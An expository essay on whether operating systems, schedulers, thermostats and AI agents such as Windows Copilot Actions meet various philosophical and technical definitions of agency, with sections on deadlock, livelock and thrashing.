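Franklin and Graesser's verdicts on spell checkers show that a program's task alone does not determine whether it is an agent. A spell checker that runs when the user asks for it is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types "might well be" one. Both look up words in a dictionary, but only the second keeps running and reads text that it has already changed.

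Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat and a bacterium meet every clause of their definition of an autonomous agent. They put the thermostat at the low end of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure", and remarked that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes.

Their main software example is Sumpy, an agent that Hongjun Song built with Franklin and a colleague to look after the files on a computer running Unix, a family of operating systems. *Control Structures for Software Agents* (Song, 1997) describes how Sumpy compresses files to save disk space and makes backups, but works only when the processor is lightly loaded. Sumpy senses by issuing Unix commands such as *ls*, which lists the files in a directory. Compressing a file changes the next listing.

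Sumpy has four layers. One wanders between directories, one compresses files, one backs them up, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Franklin and Graesser counted each layer as an agent too, because each can sense and act and has a simple agenda. A layer can suppress the ones below it, but Franklin and Graesser still considered the wandering layer autonomous, just as a person in jail is autonomous despite having lost some freedom of movement.

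| System | Do its actions change what it senses later? | Does it keep running? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Not normally | No | Not an agent |
| Spell checker run on request | Not normally | No | Typically not an agent |
| Spell checker that corrects during typing | Yes, it changes the text it reads | Yes | Might well be an agent |
| Thermostat | Yes, it changes the temperature | Yes | Agent |
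| Bacterium | Yes, it moves to new surroundings | Yes | Agent |
| Sumpy | Yes, it changes the files it lists | Yes, with periods of sleep | Agent |

### Applying the clauses to an operating system

Franklin and Graesser mention operating systems as places where software agents "live" but don't say whether operating systems are agents themselves, so the verdict below comes from applying their definition. Operating systems probably qualify, because they do work similar to that of Sumpy, which counts as an agent. Sumpy does housekeeping for a computer's disk, and Linux's kswapd daemon does the same kind of work for the computer's memory.

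An operating system must first have an environment, and there are three plausible candidates.

| Environment | What the operating system senses | How it acts | How its actions affect later sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Signals from the timer, disk and keyboard | It sets the timer and sends commands to devices | A disk that receives a request later signals that the data is ready |
| Running programs | Requests for memory, files and devices | It gives programs turns and memory, or kills them | A program can make its next request only after it gets a turn |
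| Users | Typing and mouse clicks | It changes what is on the screen | People respond to what they see |

The definition allows all three, since a system only has to be an agent with respect to some environment. The hardware and the programs are the stronger cases because the feedback is built into how the machine works. Feedback through users resembles the way an unpaid employee might change the payroll program's input, and if we accept that kind of feedback, very few programs fail the test. An operating system can also lose part of its environment, like the robot in the dark. If it runs on a computer with a disk it lacks the software to control, it can neither sense that disk nor act on it.

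Unlike the programs it runs, an operating system is literally part of its environment, because its code and records take up some of the memory it allocates. Sowa, in *Agents*, compares a software agent's need for computer time and storage to an animal's need for food, and says that the agent gets them from a host system. On an ordinary computer, the operating system is the host system and has no host of its own.

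An operating system also meets the clause about sensing, because it keeps its own count of free memory and receives signals from devices that need attention.

It is harder to say whether an operating system acts. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, argues that when someone uses a hammer, a car or a program that produces payroll cheques, the person acts and the tool is only an instrument. He holds that a thermostat, however, does act. By this standard, some of what an operating system does is not its own action. When a user double-clicks an icon, it seems natural to say that the user started the program and the operating system was the instrument. When kswapd frees memory, no user has asked it to, so the case is much closer to the thermostat.

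Operating systems easily satisfy the clause about time. In *Applications of Intelligent Agents*, Jennings and Wooldridge contrast programs such as compilers, which take an input, compute a result and finish, with systems that keep interacting with their environment, typically for long periods. They include operating systems among the latter.

So an operating system meets the definition if it has an agenda. Some of its parts apparently meet it too. The scheduler and kswapd each sense something, act on it and sense the result, which would make the operating system a collection of agents as well as a single one, like Sumpy. A routine that opens a file when a program asks for it doesn't qualify, just as the spell checker that runs on request doesn't.

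### What "its own agenda" can mean

Franklin traces an agent's agenda to its drives, the built-in sources of motivation that give rise to its goals. A drive need not be written down anywhere inside the agent. The thermostat has one drive, to keep the temperature within a range, and Franklin says this drive is wired into the mechanism. Sumpy's four drives are wired in just as firmly, but in software, and a statement of any one of them describes "a straightforward causal mechanism within the agent".

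If that is all an agenda is, an operating system has several. It has drives to keep some memory free and to keep processes' shares of the processor in line with their weights. But the payroll program also has a causal mechanism that turns hours into wages, which we could call a drive to pay people correctly. On this reading, the agenda clause excludes hardly any working program. Neither of the tests that Franklin and Graesser used against the payroll program involves its agenda, so their definition excludes programs mostly through its other clauses.

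In Franklin and Graesser's definition, an agent can have its "own" agenda without having chosen it. They imagined an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. That drive leads it both to consult George and to do what he says, so they concluded that it acts autonomously in pursuit of its own agenda. They admitted that this agent is on the fuzzy boundary of the notion and seems quite useless. An operating system that only carried out users' commands would be in the same position. Whether goals that came from a designer can really belong to the software is a separate question.

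Luck and d'Inverno define agents as objects with goals, and require autonomous agents to have motivations as well. Under this definition, a system that only serves goals it gets from others could be an agent but not an autonomous one, which may better describe George's companion.

In *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, Barnard and Simon (2003) distinguish broad agents, which include anything that helps explain a change in some system, from narrow agents, which can really direct their actions at goals. Forest fires and glaciers are broad agents. It is hard to tell real goals from apparent ones. Deciding by stipulation will probably exclude too much, while counting everything that looks purposeful will include too much. Barnard and Simon propose that an agent really pursues a goal only if it can represent that goal.

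Under this requirement, small differences in code matter. Linux's older scheduler only compared running totals, which resulted in fair shares, whereas the newer one calculates how far each process is from its fair share. The newer scheduler therefore comes closer to representing fairness as a goal, although a user watching two programs share a processor might see no difference. Franklin would count both schedulers as having the drive.

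### The "at" daemon

Barnard and Simon quote Moffat and Frijda's remark in *Where There's a Will There's an Agent* (1994) that "agent" can refer to something as trivial as the Unix *at* daemon. Moffat and Frijda contrast this with systems at the other extreme that know enough, and interact well enough, to cope with many unforeseen situations, as animals do.

The *at* daemon runs a command at a time that a user has chosen, such as printing a report at six in the morning. It seems to meet all of Franklin and Graesser's clauses. It senses the clock and a queue of waiting jobs, and it acts by starting each job when it is due. It then removes the job from the queue, which changes what it will read next. It stays ready while the computer is on, and its agenda is to do what users have asked, much like that of George's companion. Unlike a thermostat, it corrects nothing, so if the printer is out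 of paper, it doesn't try again later.

The daemon can even help the payroll program qualify. Suppose the payroll program finishes by using *at* to schedule its next run in a month. If we treat the program and the daemon as one system, it keeps going indefinitely and reads a queue that it has changed itself, though the payroll calculation is the same as before. So the self-calling payroll program that Franklin and Graesser raised as a problem for IBM's definition seems to meet their own definition too.

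Specialists have labelled such simple cases differently even when they described them in the same way. Jennings and Wooldridge call thermostats and *xbiff*, a Unix daemon that shows an icon when new email arrives, agents but not intelligent agents. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) use the same two examples but decline to call them agents because neither can act flexibly, which they define as responding to changes in good time, taking the initiative, and interacting with other agents or people. Jennings and Wooldridge co-wrote both texts, and the *Roadmap* reports no new facts about thermostats or email.

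### Dividing a class that is too large

Franklin and Graesser knew their definition was broad. They wrote of the class of agents, "No doubt it's too large to be useful as is." They kept the definition and divided the class by adding properties, as mathematicians define a very general kind of space and then prove theorems about narrower kinds. They proposed five optional properties: an agent may communicate, learn, move between machines, act without a script, or have a believable personality. If each is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

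Describing an operating system by its specific properties tells us more than just calling it an agent, a class that also includes thermostats. We can check whether it is a communicative agent that cannot move itself to another machine. This description also separates it from a thermostat, which sends its furnace a signal but doesn't exchange messages with anything.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it sounds, because mathematicians can define each added property exactly, while Franklin and Graesser's properties are often as vague as "agent". They call an agent flexible if its actions "are not scripted". An operating system follows its code at every step, but nobody wrote down in advance which process it would run at noon today, so it is unclear whether its actions count as scripted.

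One property that they thought all agents share is being goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. But a thermostat does simply act in response to its environment. They must either stop counting the thermostat as an agent or explain goals in some weaker way, perhaps as Franklin's built-in drives. Under the weaker explanation, the operating system and the *at* daemon both remain agents.

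Learning is the property most likely to separate an operating system from simpler agents, but Franklin and Graesser define it only as changing behaviour because of previous experience. The totals a scheduler keeps already make its next choice depend on which processes have run before, though its rule for choosing stays the same.

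## Agents defined by adapting their behaviour or making their own plans

Some definitions of agency require an agent to change the rule it follows when that rule stops working, or to work out a new plan for each task. These definitions would exclude an ordinary scheduler because only an engineer can change its rule.

### Would the policy change if its effects changed?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

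Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3.

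An experimenter then changes one of these probabilities and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, or if the ice now makes the mouse slip three times out of four, heading left gives the 0.7 chance of reaching the cheese. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start heading left.

Something unrelated to the cheese might have caused the mouse to change its policy. To check, the experimenter also makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If moving the cheese still changes the mouse's policy, the mouse isn't changing it in order to get the cheese. A similar check separates goals from means. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

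Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under five assumptions. One assumption is that agents always choose the policy with the best expected result, but real mice don't always do this.

To test a scheduler, we have to change what its choices do. Suppose the video player and the file compressor have running totals of 100 and 90 milliseconds, and a fault swaps them so that choosing either one runs the other. The totals still record which process ran. The scheduler chooses the compressor because its total is lower, but the player runs for 24 milliseconds and its total rises to 124. The compressor's total is still lower, so the scheduler chooses it again, and the player runs again. The gap grows from 10 milliseconds to 34 and then 58, and the compressor never runs.

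A system that adapted its policy to keep the shares fair would learn to choose the player. The scheduler will never do this, however many trials it has, so it fails the test. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat fails too. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold.

They add that designers who knew about the altered heater would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

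By this reasoning, a scheduler together with its engineers is an agent, since the engineers would notice the starved compressor and fix the code. But a payroll program together with its programmers also counts as one, because they would rewrite it if the bank began reading its figures as pence instead of pounds. Once we include the makers, the test no longer separates an operating system from other software that people maintain. The main difference is that it is harder to say when the creation of an operating system ended, since people keep changing it.

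### A scheduler that tunes itself

A scheduler could meet the definition of an agent without its engineers if it adjusted its own settings based on how they affected the computer. For example, it might try short turns and long turns every morning, measure how quickly programs respond under each, and use the better setting for the rest of the day. If the computer's owner installed a processor that took much longer to switch between processes, short turns would become wasteful, and the scheduler would lengthen them.

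However, this scheduler passes the test for almost no changes except those that affect the best length of a turn. If a fault swapped the player and the compressor, it would try both short and long turns and starve the compressor either way.

That suggests treating adaptation as a matter of degree, as Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) do in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. Building on Kenton's definition, they require an agent to act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They say a thermostat has no model of outcomes and does not adapt. A robotic gripper that revises its own settings after failed grasps ranks higher, and a person who can switch to a completely different strategy ranks higher still. The self-tuning scheduler is closest to the gripper, since its morning trials give it a very small model of the effects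 of turn length.

Whether it passes also depends on how we describe its policy. If we describe the policy as "use short turns" on Monday and "use long turns" on Tuesday, it has changed, but if we describe it as always "try both and keep the better one", it hasn't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the causal approach for requiring someone to label by hand which variables belong to the policy, and for giving only a yes or a no.

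Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a model includes. They describe a learning program in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" guides those choices by estimating the actions' rewards. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one. An operating system with several self-tuning parts could likewise count as one agent or several, depending on how detailed the model is.

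### Which description predicts better?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, judge a system by how best to describe what it does, whether or not it can adapt. A device description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

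P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals considered. M_d is the corresponding probability under the device descriptions.

Suppose an observer watches an unfamiliar program make ten choices. The agent descriptions give each actual choice a probability of 0.9, and the device descriptions give each one 0.8. Then M_g is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and M_d is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The probability that the program is an agent is 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.11), or about 0.76, compared with about 0.53 after one choice.

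Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules chose a direction based on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, and each agent description had one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell below one in 100 million. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took a clumsy route to the blue balloon, in 66 steps instead of 36, because that balloon was hard to reach.

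The result also depends on which possibilities the observer considers. In one trial the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would call the triangle an agent, while one who did not would call it a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective.

A scheduler can be described about equally well by a rule or by a goal. The rule "run the process with the lowest total" and the goal "keep the totals as even as possible" predict the same choices, so observing the scheduler gives no reason to prefer either description, and the probability of each stays at one half. Orseau and colleagues say a thermostat is on the same "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

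Simplicity can break the tie. In one version of the method, a description that takes *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the scheduler's rule takes 20 bits and its goal takes 22, the rule starts with four times the weight, and the probability that the scheduler is an agent is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. A rule can combine a goal with a general procedure for working out the best action, so a goal can be shorter than a rule only by about the length of that procedure, unless the observer also penalises rules that take a long time to compute.

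A system can score highly on this test without adapting. Part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks strong moves without searching ahead. It scores highly because its goal of winning is much simpler to describe than the huge number of apparently arbitrary numerical weights that produce its moves. But those weights are fixed. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would still play for more territory, and so would fail Kenton's test.

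An operating system is also very complicated, but it has no single goal as informative as winning is in Go, where that goal rules out most moves. The goal of keeping every program running doesn't determine which process should run next, how long it should run or which cached file to drop, so an observer could predict few of the system's decisions from it. The method therefore gives less support to calling a whole operating system an agent than its complexity might suggest.

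Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method is based only on what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also point out that the rule for a system with very few possible behaviours, such as a thermostat, is already so short that describing the system by a goal could not be shorter.

The first objection is weaker if the observer can experiment. After a fault swaps the player and the compressor, each choice the scheduler makes is further evidence for the rule over the agent description. If the agent description gives each of these mistakes a probability of 0.1, and the rule predicts each choice with near certainty, three choices reduce the odds on the agent description by a factor of about 1,000. Orseau's method then gives the same result as Kenton's, that the scheduler is not an agent, but only if someone has thought of the right experiment.

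### Three classes of information processing

Two systems can behave alike but work very differently inside. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a minimum requirement for agency based on a system's internal processing. It sorts systems into three classes by how they turn an input (I) into a response (R), with random noise written as ε.

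| Class | Equation | What can change over time |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The strength of the response, α, but never because of the input |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | Stored information about the past, while the rule T stays fixed |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | The rule T itself, which G revises after each response |

Anyone who knows α can work out a Class I system's input from its response, apart from the noise. A very simple payroll program fits this exactly. If it multiplies Ann's hours by £20 and pays her £800, dividing by 20 shows that she worked 40 hours. A payroll program that keeps a running total for the year has a memory and belongs in Class II.

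Thermostats are harder to place because Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II. Engineers normally use "bang-bang" for any control that switches fully on or fully off, so the two names usually refer to the same device.

They chose Class I because a thermostat merely acts when a reading reaches a threshold, without changing the kind of information it receives. But a thermostat that turns the heat on at 15 degrees also turns it on at 17, so nobody could work out the temperature from its response. Kagan and colleagues themselves say that a Class II rule can apply a threshold.

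McCarthy's thermostat also has a memory. It switches the heat on and off at different temperatures, so at the set temperature the heat is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling. Kagan and colleagues treat this kind of dependence on the past, called hysteresis, as a sign of memory, so by their standard his thermostat is in Class II.

The "thermostat" in their simulation is a different device, whose α switches between two values as α(t) = α_off[1 − s(t)] + α_on s(t), where s(t) alternates between 0 and 1 on a regular cycle, whatever the input. This device belongs in Class I, but it is more like a timer than a thermostat because temperature cannot switch it. The confusion affects only the boundary between the lower classes. No thermostat with a fixed rule reaches Class III, the class that matters for agency.

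An ordinary scheduler belongs in Class II because it records how long each process has run and always uses that information in the same way. The self-tuning scheduler seems to reach Class III because it sets the length of later turns based on the results of earlier ones.

Whether a system changes its own rule depends on what counts as memory and what counts as the rule. Kagan and colleagues illustrate Class II with a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. They say its rule stays the same as its resistance changes, because the equation and its constants don't change. Their Class III example is a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity according to slow averages of its recent activity. The equations for those adjustments also stay the same, so we could count the sensitivity as memory and put the device in Class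 II. We could treat the scheduler's turn length the same way.

Their measurements do show a difference. They gave both memristors a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The plain memristor's response settled to a constant strength, while the adaptive one's grew stronger as the signal sped up. But the quantities they assign to the rule differ from the memory mainly in that they change more slowly. They also put recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, in Class III. After training, such a network has a fixed rule and a changing memory, which is how they describe Class II.

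Kagan and colleagues say that reaching Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. So even on the generous reading, a self-tuning operating system meets only a minimum requirement, which a single electrical component can also meet.

### Carrying out a policy and generating one

A scheduler that changes the length of its turns is doing far less than making a plan. Foster describes this as the difference between executing a policy and generating one, and he bases his definition of an agent on it.

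Foster's main example of policy execution comes from Kubernetes, software that runs and manages programs across many computers. A Kubernetes "operator" is a program that compares the actual state of these programs with a desired state and corrects any difference. If three copies of a web server should be running and one has crashed, the operator starts another. It acts without being told to, but a developer decided in advance how it should respond, so he does not count it as an agent.

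Linux's newer scheduler does not count as an agent either, because its developers chose its formula in advance. Foster places systems on a scale from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable settings and then planners, to systems that generate policies for open-ended tasks. The self-tuning scheduler is at the second step, one above fixed procedures, and only systems near the far end count as agents.

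Foster defines an agent as something with a goal, a memory that persists between interactions, a set of possible actions and observations, and a policy generator, which works out what to do from all of these. By this definition, a system that uses a language model to pursue somebody's goal over many steps, and changes its approach when something goes wrong, is an agent, but a language model that answers a single prompt and keeps nothing is not.

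Foster agrees with the obvious objection that a language model is also a fixed function. After training, its weights stay the same while it works, just as a scheduler's formula does. Foster says the difference involves more than doing new things. A language model's designers don't have to list the relevant actions in advance or supply a model of how each action will change the situation. The language model can read a description of an unfamiliar tool, work out what the tool might be good for, and combine it with others in a way nobody planned.

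This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that an agent's underlying rule must change. Agency then depends on how much of the behaviour people settled before the system started running, which is a matter of degree. A scheduler's designers don't settle each choice beforehand either, but they do decide how the scheduler will choose, and the range of possible choices is small enough for them to analyse.

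Planning programs are a harder case for Foster, because they have devised new courses of action for decades. Remote Agent, which controlled a spacecraft about 25 years ago, made plans in response to its goals and changing conditions. Foster replies that engineers had to give such planners a formal description of the possible states, the available actions and their effects. A current AI agent often has to find out as it works what a tool does or whether it can undo an action. On this view, a scheduler with a built-in planner would still not count as an agent if its engineers had supplied the planner's complete model of the computer.

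The table shows how the three familiar cases and the self-tuning scheduler do on the four tests.

| System | Adapts its policy (Kenton) | Agent or device (Orseau) | Class (Kagan) | Generates its policy (Foster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No | Device, since its goal would have to include the same tax rules | I, or II if it keeps totals | No |
| Thermostat | No | About even | II, if it works like McCarthy's | No |
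| Ordinary scheduler | No | About even | II | No |
| Self-tuning scheduler | Yes, for the length of turns | About even | III, if turn length is part of the rule | No |

### An operating system with an AI agent inside it

In 2025 Microsoft began to build AI agents into Windows. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an experimental feature of Microsoft's AI assistant that looks at what is on the screen, reasons about it, and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Testers of early Windows versions began to receive it in November 2025. A user might ask it to crop images or rename a batch of files, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11*. In instructions quoted in heise online's *Agent Workspace*, Microsoft tells users to describe the task in their own words and says the agent will try to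 solve it.

Since then, Microsoft has made agents a larger part of Windows. Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS for AI* (2026) reports on agents that can build apps and run commands. Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company made its "execution containers" generally available. These are meant to make it safer to run agents on Windows.

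Copilot Actions is much closer to Foster's idea of an agent than any scheduler is, because the user supplies a goal and the software works out the steps. It meets his whole definition only if it also keeps a memory from one task to the next.

An agent like this can also pass Kenton's test, even though its model's weights are fixed. Suppose an update to a photo program changes the "crop" command so that it deletes the picture. An agent that read about the change, or noticed that a picture had disappeared, could switch to a different command. Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation, because the language model changes its behaviour in response to information in its context, without any change to its weights.

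Adding an AI agent to Windows doesn't change how the rest of the operating system works. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions runs under its own account, separate from the user's, and has its own desktop with limited access to what the user is doing. The user can monitor the agent and take over from it. Windows must give the agent memory and processor time, as it does for a web browser, but it can do this without representing the agent's goal.

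The answer depends on what "operating system" means. If it means the software that controls the hardware and shares it among programs, then Copilot Actions is one more program for that software to run and doesn't change its status. If it means everything Microsoft sells as Windows, then Windows now contains something much closer to an agent, but that doesn't make Windows as a whole an agent. Franklin and Graesser counted both Sumpy and its layers as agents, but they applied their definition to each separately.

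The case for the whole system would be stronger if the agent also managed the computer's resources. Suppose a user asks it to keep a video call smooth while the computer compresses files, and it has permission to change the scheduling weights. It could give the call a larger share of processor time, check whether the picture had improved, and pause the compressor if it had not. The scheduler would still apply its formula, but the weights would now come from the agent's plan for meeting the user's goal.

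Foster recommends enforcing the important limits outside the policy generator, in a small mechanism that engineers can check thoroughly, because the generator might produce any number of plans and nobody can check them all in advance. The separate account in Windows works this way, because it can keep the agent away from a file whatever plan the agent has made. This protection depends on the operating system applying access rules that people set beforehand. If the agent could rewrite those rules as part of its plan, the limits would be as unpredictable as the plan.

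## What getting stuck shows about having a goal

Software that can work out a new plan can often get round an obstacle. Most software can't make new plans, and sometimes it stops making progress. Getting stuck can look like evidence that the software has a goal, because a thing without a goal has nothing to fail at. It can also look like evidence that the software has no mind, because anything with a mind would have tried another way. Knowing how software gets stuck helps us judge between these interpretations.

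### Two processes and two locks

Programs that share data use locks. Only one process can hold a given lock at a time, and any other process that asks for it has to wait. Suppose a backup program and a photo editor both need a photo and the catalogue that lists it. The backup program locks the photo first and then the catalogue, while the editor locks them in the opposite order. Things go wrong if the scheduler switches between them at a bad moment:

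1. The backup program locks the photo.
2. The scheduler switches to the editor, which locks the catalogue.
3. The editor asks for the photo and has to wait.
4. The scheduler switches back to the backup program, which asks for the catalogue and has to wait.

Each process is now waiting for a lock that only the other can release, which is called a deadlock. *Common Concurrency Problems* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) gives an example with the same structure and points out that such code doesn't always deadlock. If the backup program gets both locks before the scheduler switches, both programs finish normally.

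Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, set out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock:

- Only one process can use each resource at a time.
- Processes keep the resources they have while they wait for more.
- Nothing can take a resource away from a process before it has finished with it.
- The processes form a circle, in which each holds something that the next one is waiting for.

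The same conditions can hold outside computers. Coffman and colleagues describe four cars at the corners of a square, each blocking the car behind it and unable to move until the car in front does. The resources are the spaces the cars occupy.

Programmers can prevent deadlocks by making sure one of the conditions never holds. In the example, if both programs locked the photo before the catalogue, they could not end up waiting for each other in a circle. This is harder in a large system such as an operating system, where the part that manages memory may need the file system to fetch data from the disk, while the file system may need memory to hold the data. According to Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, a comment in one part of Linux lists ten groups of rules about the order in which code must take locks.

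### Endless loops

A process in an endless loop keeps running without waiting for anything. Suppose a program counts down from 7 in steps of 2 and stops only when it reaches exactly zero. It counts 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, skipping zero, and never stops. The scheduler keeps giving it processor time, whereas a deadlocked process gets none, but both look frozen to a user.

An operating system can often detect from its records that processes are deadlocked, but no general procedure can determine whether any given program will run forever, a limit known as the halting problem.

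Two processes can also get stuck while both stay busy. Suppose we rewrite the backup program and the editor so that each releases its first lock if it can't get the second, and starts again. If they do this at the same times, each may keep failing because the other holds the lock it needs. Programmers call this livelock, and it resembles two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. One remedy is to make each process wait a random time before trying again.

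Whether an endless loop is a fault depends on what the program is for. The cron daemon is supposed to keep checking the time for as long as the computer is on, but a payroll program that never finished would be broken.

### One program too many

A computer is thrashing when it spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory and does little useful work. Operating systems divide memory into blocks of equal size, called pages, and use a disk or other slower device to store pages that don't fit. When a program refers to a missing page, it has to wait while the operating system fetches it, usually after removing another page to make room.

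Suppose a computer has room for 1,000 pages and each program is actively using 300. Three programs need 900 pages, so they fit. A fourth brings the total to 1,200, so whenever the operating system fetches a page for one program, it removes a page that some program will soon need again.

Denning (1968), in *Thrashing*, showed why the result is a collapse and not a gradual slowdown. If *m* is the probability that a program's next reference is to a missing page, and *T* is the number of references it could have made in the time it takes to fetch a page, then the fraction of time the program can spend running is

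e = 1 ÷ (1 + mT)

*T* was about 10,000 for the fastest rotating storage of the 1960s. With four programs, 200 of the 1,200 pages are missing at any time. If each program uses all its pages equally often, one reference in six is to a missing page, and each program runs only 1 ÷ (1 + 10,000/6), or about 0.06%, of the time.

| Programs | Pages needed | References to missing pages | Processor time in use |
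|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | None, once the pages are loaded | Up to 100% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1 in 6 | About 0.24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1 in 3 | About 0.15% |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 in 9 | About 0.14% |

Real programs use some pages more than others, so they would refer to missing pages less often. But even if only one reference in 1,000 were to a missing page, each program would run only about 9% of the time (1 ÷ (1 + 10)).

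Some early operating systems made thrashing worse by starting more programs when the processor was often idle, according to *Thrashing*, a Brooklyn College teaching page. This makes sense if the processor has too little work, but during thrashing it is idle because programs are waiting for pages, and each new program adds to the shortage of memory. *Thrashing & Load Control*, lecture slides from Florida State University, describes this as a positive feedback loop. The operating system is then like a thermostat attached to a heater that cools the room, because its response makes the problem worse. In McCarthy's terms, we could say that the system correctly believes the processor is idle but wrongly believes the processor needs more work.

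Denning (1996) recalled that in the 1960s nobody knew how to calculate how many programs would trigger the collapse, because that number changed with the workload. He solved this by letting a program run only if there was room for its working set, the pages it was using. In the example, three programs would run while the fourth waited. The fourth would make no progress for a while, but the computer would be working as it should.

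### What exactly is stuck?

When someone says "the computer is stuck", the problem may be in one process, in the operating system or in the whole computer.

| Problem | What is failing to make progress | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock between two programs | Those two processes | The operating system, and processes that don't need their locks |
| Endless loop in a program | That process | The operating system and other processes, which get less processor time |
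| Deadlock inside the operating system | Part of the operating system, and any process that needs it | Processes that don't need that part |
| Thrashing | The computer as a whole, which does very little useful work | Each process, but extremely slowly |

In the first two cases, the operating system is no more stuck than a receptionist is when two visitors each insist that the other go through a door first. In a thrashing computer, each part may be following its rules. One part fetches the pages that programs need, another runs whichever process is ready, and a third starts more programs when the processor is idle. If failure is evidence of a goal, thrashing is evidence of a goal held by the whole computer, or by the people using it, and not by any of these parts.

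### Does being stuck imply a goal?

Being stuck means failing to make progress, and progress has to be towards something. A boulder at the bottom of a valley has stopped moving, but it isn't stuck unless somebody wanted it to go further. So if a process is stuck, there must be a norm by which its behaviour counts as success or failure. According to this argument, anyone who says an operating system is stuck has already accepted that it has a goal.

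Getting stuck doesn't show that a thing has a goal, because the norm it fails to meet may be somebody else's. A drawer has no goals, but it can get stuck because the person pulling it has one. The payroll program can also get stuck if another process has locked the file of hours it needs, but the people waiting for their wages provide a norm whether or not the program has one.

The four conditions for deadlock don't involve success or failure either. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau illustrate deadlock with a short piece of code in a file called deadlock.c. If a teacher runs it to show students a deadlock and it locks up, it has met all four conditions and done what she wanted.

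McCarthy discussed a similar case, a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it. He justified this by arguing that our language lets us distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. But calling the system broken applies a standard that doesn't come from any of the parts individually.

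The argument is more convincing when the system itself contains the standard. If Linux's kswapd daemon can't free enough memory, it has missed a target that its own code checks, whatever an observer may think. The deadlocked backup program has no such standard, because it never compares its progress with the progress it should have made. This is a real difference between kswapd and the drawer, but somebody chose how kswapd's target is set, so it remains an open question whether the goal is the software's own.

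### Romeo and the iron filings

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), treated getting stuck as a sign that mind is absent. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings follow a fixed path that may or may not reach the end, whereas for Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and he can change the path indefinitely.

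The deadlocked programs behave like the filings. The editor could release the catalogue, let the backup program finish and then try again, but it keeps waiting. The scheduler from the earlier example also behaves like the filings, because it keeps choosing the compressor even though a fault makes the player run instead.

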